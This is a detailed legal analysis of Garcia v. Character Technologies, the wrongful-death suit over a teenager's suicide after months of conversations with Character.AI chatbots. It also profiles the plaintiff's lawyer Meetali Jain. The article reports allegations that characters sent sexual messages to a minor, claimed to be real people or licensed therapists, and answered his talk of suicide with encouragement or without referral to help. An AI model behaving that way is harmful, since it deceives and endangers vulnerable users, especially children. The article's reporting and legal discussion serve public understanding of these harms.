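# Meetali Jain on chatbot product liability and Garcia v. Character Technologies

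## Who is Meetali Jain, and what was Garcia v. Character Technologies about?

Meetali Jain is a human rights lawyer in the United States and the founder and executive director of Tech Justice Law (TJL), a nonprofit that sues technology companies on behalf of people who say a product harmed them. She is best known as co-counsel in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed that suit in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI. It was the first wrongful-death suit in the country against an AI chatbot company. A federal judge let most of the claims go forward in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle before trial in January 2026. In August 2026, TIME named Jain one of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Meetali Jain*, 2026).

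### Jain and Tech Justice Law

According to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*, Jain began her career after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by representing detainees accused of terrorism, some at Guantanamo Bay, and by organising in South Asian and Muslim communities that faced surveillance and racial profiling. She clerked for a federal judge in California and for Justice Yvonne Mokgoro on the Constitutional Court of South Africa, practised at two American law firms, and taught human rights and constitutional law in both countries. She came to technology in 2017, when she began working on online disinformation as campaign and legal director of the advocacy group Avaaz. In 2021 she moved to Reset Tech, where she focused on American technology law and policy.

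In *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), a podcast interview for the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, Jain explained why she returned to litigation. Around 2018 and 2019, her nonprofit at the time was documenting hate speech on Facebook against Muslims in the Indian state of Assam. Her team sent the company spreadsheets of posts, and Facebook took down perhaps a third of them. Facebook also offered to make the team a "trusted partner" in content moderation, which she found absurd given the difference in size between the two organisations. Legislation disappointed her too, because industry lobbyists defeated most bills and the few that passed faced constitutional challenges in court. She concluded that much of the work of holding these companies to account was already happening in court.

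Jain founded TJL in 2023 to support lawsuits brought by private lawyers and state attorneys general. TJL would find them experts and file amicus briefs, the written arguments that outsiders to a case submit to the court. Jain did not expect to bring suits of her own so soon, but Garcia got in touch about a year later.

The organisation is still small, and its team page lists seven people, including a legal fellow and a communications consultant. A New York Times article of May 2026, reprinted as The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, reported that Jain employed four lawyers and had taken part in nearly half of the more than two dozen suits then pending over harm linked to chatbot conversations. TJL is a registered charity that relies on individual donors and philanthropic foundations. According to Tech Justice Law's *Donate* page, it takes no money from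 technology companies, their foundations or their trade associations, so that no company can influence which cases it brings.

Two other organisations worked with TJL on Garcia's case, according to Tech Justice Law's press release at filing, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*. The Social Media Victims Law Center was co-counsel. Its founding attorney, Matthew Bergman, set up the firm in 2021 to use product liability law against social media companies, and the Garcia complaint applies the same approach to AI. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns to change the technology industry's incentives, served as expert consultant. According to the center's *Litigation Case Study*, its staff taught the lawyers how Character.AI worked, researched the app's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots, and helped shape the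 public argument about the case. The center's findings on the app are useful, but they come from a participant on Garcia's side.

### The app and its characters

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in November 2021. Character.AI users exchange messages with chatbots that play characters such as fictional people, celebrities, teachers and therapists. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce language, generates the characters' messages. The company creates some characters, and users create others by supplying a name, a description and some instructions. Users can also set up a persona for themselves, which changes how the characters respond.

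Garcia's lawyers pressed hard on how much control users have over the characters they create. In Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), an interview two weeks after the filing, Jain said that her side had tested the app by creating characters with explicit instructions to avoid kissing and sexual activity, and that the chatbots produced such content within minutes anyway. If that result holds generally, the company's model influences a conversation more than the user who created the character does, and the company has a weaker case for treating the output as someone else's content.

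The complaint's central charge is about what it calls anthropomorphic design, which makes software seem human. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway listed examples from Garcia's allegations. An ellipsis appeared beside a character's name, as if someone were typing. Messages included stuttering and filler sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Camille Carlton, policy director at the Center for Humane Technology, gave another example, in which a character would apologise for a slow reply by saying it had been having dinner. The app displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. Jain acknowledged the notice, but said the therapist characters would contradict it within minutes and claim to be licensed professionals.

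The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month. App stores listed it as suitable for children aged 12 and over until the summer of 2024.

### What Garcia alleged about her son

Almost everything public about Sewell's last year comes from his mother's side of the case, and Character Technologies never had to answer it before a jury. Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*, alleged that he began to decline soon after he started using the app in April 2023, spending more time alone in his bedroom and quitting the junior varsity basketball team. By August he had lost interest in his classes and was often tired during the day. His school cited him six times for lateness and once disciplined him for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began to pay the app's monthly fee with a cash card meant for snacks.

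Sewell talked to many characters, mostly named after figures in the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, and above all to one called Daenerys Targaryen. Jain told the Center for Humane Technology that the earliest conversations the lawyers could see were harmless, consisting of factual questions and banter. Over the following months they became a shared fantasy in which Sewell played the character's lover and protector. Garcia alleged that the chatbots sent him sexual messages even though he had mentioned his age in the chats. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a single day without the character.

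His parents saw that something was wrong and found him a therapist, whom he saw five times in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and recommended less time on social media, but did not know that Sewell was using Character.AI. Garcia relied on the therapist's not knowing to show how well hidden the danger was. A defence lawyer could have used the diagnosis to argue that he had troubles the app did not cause. Jain did not claim that the app was the only influence on him, and said of other factors in his life, "I don't think any of us are disputing that."

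Garcia alleged that when Sewell wrote about suicide, the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject and once responded to his doubts with encouragement. Jain, however, said the character sometimes dissuaded him and sometimes asked what his plans were. She said that in the conversations available to the lawyers, there was no notice advising him to seek help, and nothing alerted his parents.

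On 23 February 2024, after Sewell got into trouble at school, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it on 28 February and opened the app. He wrote to the Daenerys character that he would come home to her, and the reply asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the reply urged him to do so. He died that evening. Nothing in these last messages mentions death. Garcia's reading of them depends on the earlier conversations, in which, as Jain recounted them, Sewell had said that he was tired of his life and wanted to join the character in her world. (Conway's order misprints the year of these events as 2025. The complaint, which Garcia filed in October 2024, has the correct date.)

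Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed further statements from the minutes before her son's death. She had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets.

### The suit and the company's reply

Garcia is also a lawyer, and she has since started a foundation to warn people about chatbots, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) dates her first contact with Jain to May 2024. Jain remembers an email on a Friday afternoon. She telephoned Garcia and decided within minutes that this was the case her group had been waiting for, one in which generative AI had harmed a child. She told the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect that after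 hanging up, she had to look up what Character.AI was. When she called around for help, she found that a youth organisation already knew about the problem because its members' friends were using these apps.

The complaint is stamped 22 October 2024, and the lawyers announced it the next day. Garcia sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas personally, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. She dropped Alphabet from the case the following April. She sued Google because, she alleged, it had contributed technology and computing power to the app. She sought damages and an injunction, a court order that would restrain Character Technologies' conduct, partly to stop it from using her son's data to train its models. Jain summarized the case by saying that the company had released a chatbot app before making sure it had adequate safeguards.

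Five months later Garcia discovered that Character.AI was hosting a chatbot based on her dead son. Her lawyers searched the app and found several more, some with his name and picture, as Fortune (2025) reported. Jain tried one and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the voice was "eerily similar".

The company denied the allegations and otherwise declined to comment while the case was pending, according to a BBC report relayed by The Western Journal. In court it made mainly legal arguments. It said that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, that product liability did not apply because the app was a service, and that it had owed Sewell no legal duty. After the settlement, a spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers.

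### The legal ideas

A wrongful-death suit is a civil case in which relatives or the dead person's estate seek money from someone they say wrongfully caused the death. They must show that their claim is more likely true than not. Garcia sued both for herself and for the estate. Such a suit must be based on an underlying wrong, and she alleged several. Negligence and strict product liability matter most here.

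Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care where the law imposes a duty to do so. That duty was an obstacle for Garcia because Florida law does not ordinarily hold one person liable for another's suicide unless the defendant had taken custody and control of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell. But Conway found a duty under the Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who is in a position to control that risk, must take precautions against it. She held that releasing the app met this test on the facts Garcia alleged.

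A plaintiff must also prove causation, which looks like the harder part of any suicide case. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the New York Times that isolating a single cause is impossible in most of the later suits against OpenAI. But tort law does not usually require a single cause. A jury could have found that the app contributed enough to Sewell's death to make the company liable, even if other things contributed too.

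Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm that its defective product causes, however careful it was, so a plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Garcia alleged a design defect, which is a flaw in how a product was planned rather than a fault in making one unit of it. She also alleged that the company failed to warn users or parents of the app's dangers, and that a warning would have prevented the harm because she would have kept Sewell off the app. But strict liability applies only to products, and whether a chatbot is one was in dispute from the start.

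The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts what the government may do about speech. It can also determine the outcome of a lawsuit between private parties, because a court that awards damages over speech is using government power. Character Technologies argued that its users' rights to receive what the chatbots produced, which lawyers call listeners' rights, barred all of Garcia's claims. It did not claim that the chatbots themselves had rights. At that early stage, Conway declined to accept the company's argument. Accepting it would have ended the case with no inquiry into how the company designed the app.

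Conway considered all this on motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case early. Without hearing witnesses or weighing evidence, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would plausibly entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that even on Garcia's version of events, the conduct was not outrageous in the sense that Florida law requires, and that it was aimed at Sewell rather than Garcia, his mother, who was not present for it.

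The other claims survived, some without much scrutiny. One rested on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. It went forward because neither side had offered more than bare assertions about whether the chatbot's messages fit that description. Conway's statement that Sewell "became addicted to the app" restates an allegation, as does the rest of her summary of the facts. Garcia would have had to prove it at trial, but the parties settled first.

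## How can a chatbot be a defective product in law?

Garcia could sue for negligence whether or not Character.AI was a product, but her strict liability claims depended on it being one. The usual justification for strict liability comes from *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), in which the California Supreme Court held that manufacturers, rather than the people they injure, should bear the cost of defective products. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, California also wanted to give manufacturers a reason to anticipate dangers and design safer goods.

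Garcia's lawyers applied that reasoning to AI. Her original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), alleged that developers could make generative AI much safer for minors at negligible or no extra production cost.

### Why words are not usually products

Florida has no fixed definition of a product. Its Supreme Court took the strict liability rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement lists cars, water heaters and chairs as examples of products. A later edition defines a product as tangible personal property. Other things, such as electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way.

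Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, as Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025). In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut rejected her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the plaintiffs blamed games, films and internet material for killings by someone who had consumed them. A federal appeals court reasoned that a physical object carrying an idea can be a product, but the idea itself cannot.

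On this view, a game cartridge is a defective product if it catches fire, but not if the game on it gives a player a violent idea. Without this limit, even writers and publishers who had taken every care could owe damages for what a reader did next.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and so fell outside product law. The older cases help chatbot companies because a chatbot's output is almost all text. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Cornell law professor Alexandra Lahav described the chatbot suits as "on the line between speech and a product."

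### Separating the app from the conversation

Garcia's lawyers replied that an app could be a service in some respects and a product in others, and that the company was demanding an all-or-nothing answer. In filings of March 2025, summarised in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), they pointed to the lack of age checks and filters for obscene material, and argued that adding them would not change how the company offered its supposed speech. They also argued that Florida law already recognised software applications as products.

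Conway drew on two Florida cases that had made a similar distinction. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. A state trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the recommendation was to treat a dating app as a product because the plaintiff was challenging Grindr's own choices, such as omitting age detection and showing the nearest users first, rather than what users wrote to one another.

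Neither case carries much weight as precedent. *Brookes* is a trial court's decision, which does not bind other courts. Conway acknowledged in a footnote that the *Grindr* recommendation never became a ruling, because the parties ended the case after Grindr objected.

Courts elsewhere have split over whether social media platforms are products. A California state court found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, though it did not consider whether the recommendation algorithm might be a product. The same year, a federal court in California looked at particular functions of several platforms and found that some of the alleged defects resembled defects in physical goods.

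Conway took the second approach, holding that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The same app can therefore be a product for one allegation but not for another.

Conway's holding covered the app but excluded the expressions within it, which the LLM generates. TJL, on Garcia's side, described the result more broadly, announcing that Character.AI's LLM was a product and not merely a service. *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), by the Winston & Strawn lawyers Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, kept Conway's exclusion. Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending design-focused analysis from social media to standalone AI systems, but one trial court's ruling on a motion to dismiss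 is weak evidence of a trend.

In a post on his law blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman thought Conway should have stopped her analysis much earlier. He holds that product liability covers only chattels, meaning movable physical goods, and that internet services are never chattels. That rule would be clear, but it is hard to reconcile with how the later Restatement treats electricity.

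### Sorting the allegations

Conway found that Garcia's complaint made allegations about both content and design. The content allegations concerned the sexual messages and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design allegations were that the app failed to confirm users' ages, lacked reporting tools, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material.

Age checks and reporting tools are easy to classify as design, because the company could add either without changing what a character writes. A filter is harder to classify, because a plaintiff can show that the lack of one caused harm only by pointing to messages it should have blocked, and choosing what to block is a judgement about content. Garcia's complaint asked for filters that would stop self-harm material from reaching users.

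The human mannerisms are the hardest to classify as design or content. The ellipsis that imitates typing is part of the app's interface, but "Uhm" and a character's insistence that it is a real person are text from the LLM, just like the sexual messages. One could argue that these mannerisms are design because the company built its model to write that way. Garcia's lawyers argued similarly that the company had designed a chatbot it knew, or should have known, would produce the harmful messages. If that is enough to make something a design claim, very little would count as content.

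Goldman calls the whole distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is largely right about the mannerisms and the filter, but his argument is much weaker for age checks. He also argues that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. After he wrote this, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages, so his objection is now too broad, at least for sexual material.

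Conway still had to connect the design defects to a harm that, on Garcia's account, came through conversations. She did so in one sentence, writing that the harmful interactions were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That seems too strong for each of the four defects:

- An age check would not have kept Sewell out if it had merely enforced the app's own rating, which admitted children of 12. It would have mattered only if the company had also barred older minors or given them a different version.
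- A reporting tool would have helped only if Sewell or someone else had used it.
- A filter for indecent content might have blocked the sexual messages. It would probably have let through the final exchange, which mentioned neither sex nor death.
- Without the human mannerisms, the characters could have written much the same things, though perhaps with less hold over him.

The allegations better support the weaker claim that the defects made the harmful exchanges more likely or more damaging, and that claim might have been enough for a jury.

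Conway's argument could also apply to every message on any app, since each is possible only because of how someone designed the app. The mother in *Wilson* could have said that the game's design made its violent ideas possible, and the rule against treating ideas as products would then have protected nobody. The distinction between design and ideas works better if a plaintiff must identify a feature that is defective whatever the characters write, and show that it contributed to the harm. Conway did not spell out such a test.

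### Proving that a defect caused the death

Conway's holding let the product claims proceed, but it would have made causation harder to prove at trial. Garcia would have had to show that a defect in the app's design, and not just the conversations, contributed to her son's death.

Her original complaint cited three kinds of evidence: Sewell's rapid decline after he began using the app, his therapist's view that some sort of addiction was responsible, and his last conversation with the chatbot. The decline shows only timing, and the conversation is mostly evidence about content. The therapist's view is weaker than it sounds, because the therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

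Character Technologies argued in a court filing that the chatbot had explicitly discouraged Sewell from suicide, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Jain accepted that it sometimes had. Goldman's doubts about isolating a cause also apply, and the two sides' experts would probably have disagreed about what the app added to Sewell's other troubles.

The plaintiffs answered the causation argument in a September 2025 brief, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. They argued that juries normally decide causation, and that it was too early to demand proof while they were still gathering evidence. They also cited a message Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died, which they called "powerful evidence" of a causal link. The public version of the brief omits the message, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

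### The other claims

Most of Garcia's remaining claims did not depend on whether the app was a product. For negligence, she first argued that the company owed Sewell a duty because it controlled a chatbot aimed at minors. Conway noted that she cited no authority for this. The duty came instead from the Florida Supreme Court's foreseeable-risk rule in *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992). An appeals court could therefore have reversed the product ruling without affecting the negligence claim.

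On failure to warn, the defence argued that Garcia had not described any habit of monitoring her son's technology, using parental controls or reading software warnings. Conway knew of no rule that a plaintiff must plead a history of heeding warnings, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app. The defence could have raised the point again at trial, because a warning that nobody would have read cannot prevent an injury. Goldman asked whether Garcia, who was not the user, would have seen a warning. Garcia's complaint partly answers his question, since in it she asked the court to order warnings to parents as well as to minors.

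Negligence per se lets a plaintiff rely on the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness. Garcia based such a claim on Florida's statute on simulated sexual activity. The claim survived because neither side argued it properly, and it was probably the weakest of those that went forward. Goldman doubted that a text conversation counts as simulated sex, or that the company had the state of mind the statute requires.

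The claim for deceptive trade practices rested on characters that insisted they were real people and others that claimed to be licensed therapists. Garcia alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real, and Conway found that sufficient. Garcia did not specifically allege that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences. Goldman objects that the characters' statements were part of the fiction and not marketing. His argument is stronger for a character from *Game of Thrones* than for one labelled as a psychologist, because a user may reasonably take that label to describe what the company offers.

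Unjust enrichment means unfairly keeping a benefit without paying for it. Here the benefit was Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. The company replied that he got the app's premium features in return. Conway would not say at that stage that this was adequate payment, or that the user agreement covered Sewell's data. Goldman warned that a broad version of this claim would make much of privacy law redundant, because almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to win repeat business.

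Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow Garcia to amend it. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they call conduct outrageous, and Sewell's interactions with the characters all took place on a screen. Garcia was also absent at the time, and Conway cited a Florida case in which parents who learned only later of their daughter's sexual abuse could not recover.

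### Two routes to Google

Google neither made nor distributed Character.AI, so Garcia needed some other basis for holding it responsible. Conway accepted two at this stage.

One of Garcia's arguments against Google was that it had supplied a component. The supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier played a substantial role in building the part into the finished product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. Conway said that similarity to technology Google had already made public would not be enough, but she read the complaint as alleging more. On Google's role in the integration, she pointed to Garcia's allegation that the product would not have existed without Google's cloud computing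 services.

This last step is doubtful, because supplying computing power, even on a very large scale, is different from helping decide how a model behaves in an app.

Later evidence also weakened the claim. Conway had given Garcia 90 days to investigate whether a Florida court had power over the two founders, who lived in California. In August 2025 Shazeer again asked to be dismissed from the case and gave a sworn declaration, now an exhibit to Garcia's testimony. He said that the company had built a new LLM using research he had published while at Google, but none of Google's trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle supplied most of its computing power until March 2023. The agreement with Google Cloud followed in May, a month after Sewell started using the app. Shazeer was a defendant, and no jury weighed his account. If it is accurate,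 Garcia would have had trouble identifying any part that Google supplied, though Google's computers may have run the app for most of the time Sewell used it.

Goldman feared that the component theory would expose any company that lets others build on its LLM to strict liability for whatever they built. That would push AI developers not to share their models. The law limits this danger by requiring a defect in the model or a substantial role in the integration. But the defect alleged in Garcia was the model's human-like quality, which many general-purpose models share.

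The other route was aiding and abetting, which required Garcia to show that Google actually knew of Character Technologies' wrongdoing and gave it substantial help. It was not enough for Google to have been careless or reckless in not knowing.

Conway held that allegations about earlier events at Google could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. According to those allegations, the company's founders were still at Google in 2021 when they wanted to release LaMDA, a conversational LLM they had worked on there. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into such a model's text.

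The plaintiffs later added a declaration from Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. She said that she and her co-authors had warned in a paper written in 2020 that applications that convincingly mimic humans bring "risk of extreme harms". By her account, Google fired her that December after she refused to take her name off the paper unless the company explained why she should.

These warnings show that people at Google understood the general danger, but not that Google knew of a defect in a particular app that another company launched in 2022. In one of the cases Conway relied on, the bank had much more specific knowledge, because its own investigator had looked into a fraudster's accounts and found unusual activity. Goldman also pointed out that Conway could not consider any corrections that Google or Character Technologies had made after the 2021 decision. Evidence of such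 corrections might have defeated the inference at the next stage.

Conway again relied on the cloud services when she considered whether Google had given substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court had refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding terrorists who used their platforms as anyone else could. Conway distinguished that case because Garcia alleged that Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. The cloud evidence supports this claim better than it supports the component theory, since a company can assist a wrong without designing anything.

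In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character Technologies' LLM and rehired both founders and several other employees. The deal came five months after Sewell's death, so it could not have contributed to it. Law360 reported that Garcia's lawyers used the deal to support an argument about motive, saying Google had let the founders develop a product that it considered too risky for its own brand, then paid to get the technology back. Google replied that Character Technologies was an entirely separate company that it had no control over. Garcia added detail to the aiding-and-abetting claims in an amended complaint in July 2025, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

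## Did the court decide that chatbot output is not protected speech?

No, the court left the question open. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote in an order filed on 21 May 2025 that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at "this stage" of the case. She could have returned to the question once the parties had gathered evidence, but they settled first.

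Many people thought she had gone further. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that she had ruled AI output unprotected by the First Amendment. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition made much the same claim in a headline, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The trade association NetChoice, which wanted the ruling overturned, described it the same way.

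Whether the judge decided the question or left it open hardly mattered to Character Technologies at the time, because the company had to keep defending the claims either way. But it matters a lot to later courts, which have much less to follow when a question is left open.

### How Conway reasoned

Character Technologies based its defence on its users' rights as listeners, and Garcia replied that the company could not invoke other people's rights. Conway ruled that it could. Courts usually require people to assert only their own rights, but they make an exception for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. One of her examples was *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Because Garcia wanted to restrict the distribution of Character.AI, the company could likewise assert its users'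 rights. Conway added in a footnote that the chatbot itself has no rights, citing an appeals court's 1983 decision about a talking cat.

The company still had to show that there was speech for its users to receive. It compared its characters to those in video games, and conversations with them to conversations on social media. The Supreme Court had protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's posts into a feed. Conway thought the company had to show how chatbots resemble these media, not just say that they do, and it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

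Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a human who intends to express something. They took this requirement from a test courts use to decide whether conduct, such as burning a flag, conveys enough of a message to be protected. The company objected that the test does not apply to words. Conway agreed that the test is for conduct and did not adopt Garcia's intent requirement. But she reasoned that since courts use the test to decide whether conduct is sufficiently like speech, speech must itself be expressive. The company therefore could not win just because its output consists of words.

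To decide whether the output was expressive, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett said that an algorithm written to remove posts taking a particular position carries out a human choice. She was less sure about a platform whose owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool and let an LLM determine which posts are hateful. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to the second case, but gave no further reason for doubting that it was expressive. She then cited a recent decision by another judge in her district, who had no binding authority to follow, faced a split among other courts, and declined to dismiss allegations so early in the case.

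### How Jain and TJL described the ruling

Jain called the ruling "historic" in a statement published the same day by the Center for Humane Technology, and said that it "sets a new precedent" for accountability across the AI industry. She spoke about Garcia's access to the courts and about a defective product, but did not mention the speech question.

In its own statement, which the Transparency Coalition quoted, TJL accurately said that the defendants had "failed to convince the Court" that the harms resulted from protected speech.

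According to Tech Justice Law's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Conway "correctly concluded at the motion to dismiss stage" that chatbot outputs lack the human intent necessary for speech. She did not conclude this. The closest thing in her order is the passage from Barrett, who asked whether a human being had made an expressive choice and left the question open. Tech Justice Law has attributed to the judge an argument that Garcia's lawyers made.

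### The case against the ruling

The most damaging criticism comes from *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. It points out that Conway had accepted that the case was about users' rights to receive speech. In the opinion she relied on, Barrett doubted whether a platform makes an editorial choice when it leaves moderation to a machine, which is a different question.

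Two digital rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported this point in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) by citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about mail containing foreign propaganda. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether a foreign government had a right to send the propaganda, because Americans had a right to receive it. If a listener's right does not depend on the speaker's, it matters much less whether anyone at Character Technologies intended a given message. Garcia's side could answer that human beings wrote the propaganda and nobody doubted that it was speech. A right to receive speech does not settle whether text that no person composed counts as speech. *Lamont* therefore weakens Conway's use of Barrett but does not prove that the company was right.

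Critics also thought *Brown* should have been enough. Conway quoted the passage about characters and dialogue, both of which Character.AI plainly has. The company's brief may have been thin, but that passage gave her the explanation she faulted the company for omitting. AEI noted that the Court in *Brown* had also addressed interactivity when it observed that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been steering plots since 1969.

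FIRE (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, added that the First Amendment would surely protect fan fiction based on *Game of Thrones* or a chat with an impersonator dressed as one of its characters. Those examples are less helpful than the video game because a person chooses the words in each.

Other critics, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the human speakers are the people who build and use the chatbot. They said that developers select the training data, and workers label it and grade the answers of draft versions by the company's standards. The company then writes instructions about which topics to avoid or emphasise, and users shape the output through their prompts. The groups cited *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable companies, to argue that a speaker does not need perfect control over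 the resulting message.

FIRE made a similar argument, citing Garcia's own complaint. The complaint had blamed the defendants' "words, what they said to Sewell through their C.AI product", and alleged that they program and control every character. Those allegations fit awkwardly with the claim that no human intended to express anything. Her lawyers could have replied that controlling how a model generally behaves is different from intending to say a particular sentence.

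Arguing that the messages are the company's own expression would also make it easier to hold Character Technologies responsible for them, which may be why it relied only on its users' rights. That argument also depends on facts about how the company trained its model, which the parties had barely begun to investigate, so Conway had a reason to wait before ruling on it. The argument from listeners' rights depends on far fewer facts, so waiting to rule on that one is harder to defend.

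Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, responded the day after the order in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by the magazine *Reason*. She addressed another of Barrett's doubts, about algorithms that simply give users whatever they will like. Bambauer argued that a film is still speech even if the studio chooses every costume and line of dialogue to please paying audiences. She also noted that Conway's discussion of product liability refers to the "ideas or expressions within the app". This is a good observation, but a judge can use an ordinary word without deciding a constitutional question.

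Bambauer agreed with Conway's product holding, because claims about age checks and user controls avoid the free speech defences that media companies usually raise. Her larger disagreement was about the duty of care. Reason's *A Teen Killed Himself After Talking to a Chatbot* quotes her conclusion that the tragedy did not justify making the industry keep people safe "from their own expressive explorations".

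### What would follow if AI output were not speech

Much of the alarm was about what governments could do with such a rule. FIRE asked whether governments could ban AI systems from criticising officials, or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of their answers. It also asked whether incumbents could stop challengers from using AI to write campaign material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

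Someone who publishes a leaflet drafted by AI is still speaking, whether or not the draft itself counts as speech. FIRE answered that several appeals courts have refused to separate speech from the process of creating it, because a government could otherwise suppress speech by restricting how it is made. A ruling that AI output is never speech would therefore be a real danger, but Conway did not make that ruling, and several of FIRE's examples are objections to it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were more careful, arguing that even a temporary refusal to decide could encourage legislators to regulate what chatbots say.

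FIRE also argued that if LLM output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone, although several people have sued AI companies for defamation. This argument is less convincing, because a court could treat a false sentence as a statement under defamation law without deciding that the Constitution protects the program that produced it.

If Conway had treated the chatbot's messages as speech, Character Technologies could have used an older group of cases against every claim based on what the characters wrote to Sewell. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold television networks liable for the effect of violent programmes on a minor who had allegedly become addicted to them. Courts have rejected similar claims against publishers, musicians and game designers.

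### The arguments on Garcia's side

On 31 March 2025, before the ruling, a law clinic at the University of Colorado filed an amicus brief on behalf of three youth organisations in support of Garcia. According to Grigic's summary, *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the brief argued that an LLM produces text by applying statistical methods to its training data, without human intent or expressive purpose. It compared free speech to copyright, which does not cover work that no human created. It also urged Conway not to decide the First Amendment issue before the parties had developed the facts.

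The last argument is closest to what Conway did. The copyright comparison is weak, because copyright determines who owns a work, while the First Amendment also protects people who want to read it. The argument about statistics describes how an LLM picks words but leaves out the human choices the critics emphasised.

Garcia's side also had a fallback, because a rule about a product's design may be constitutional even if the chatbot's output is speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws pass. They apply the more lenient intermediate scrutiny to many rules that affect speech only incidentally. Under that test, the government must show an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny when it upheld the Texas age-verification law, and a requirement that Character.AI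 check ages would have had a fair chance of passing the same test.

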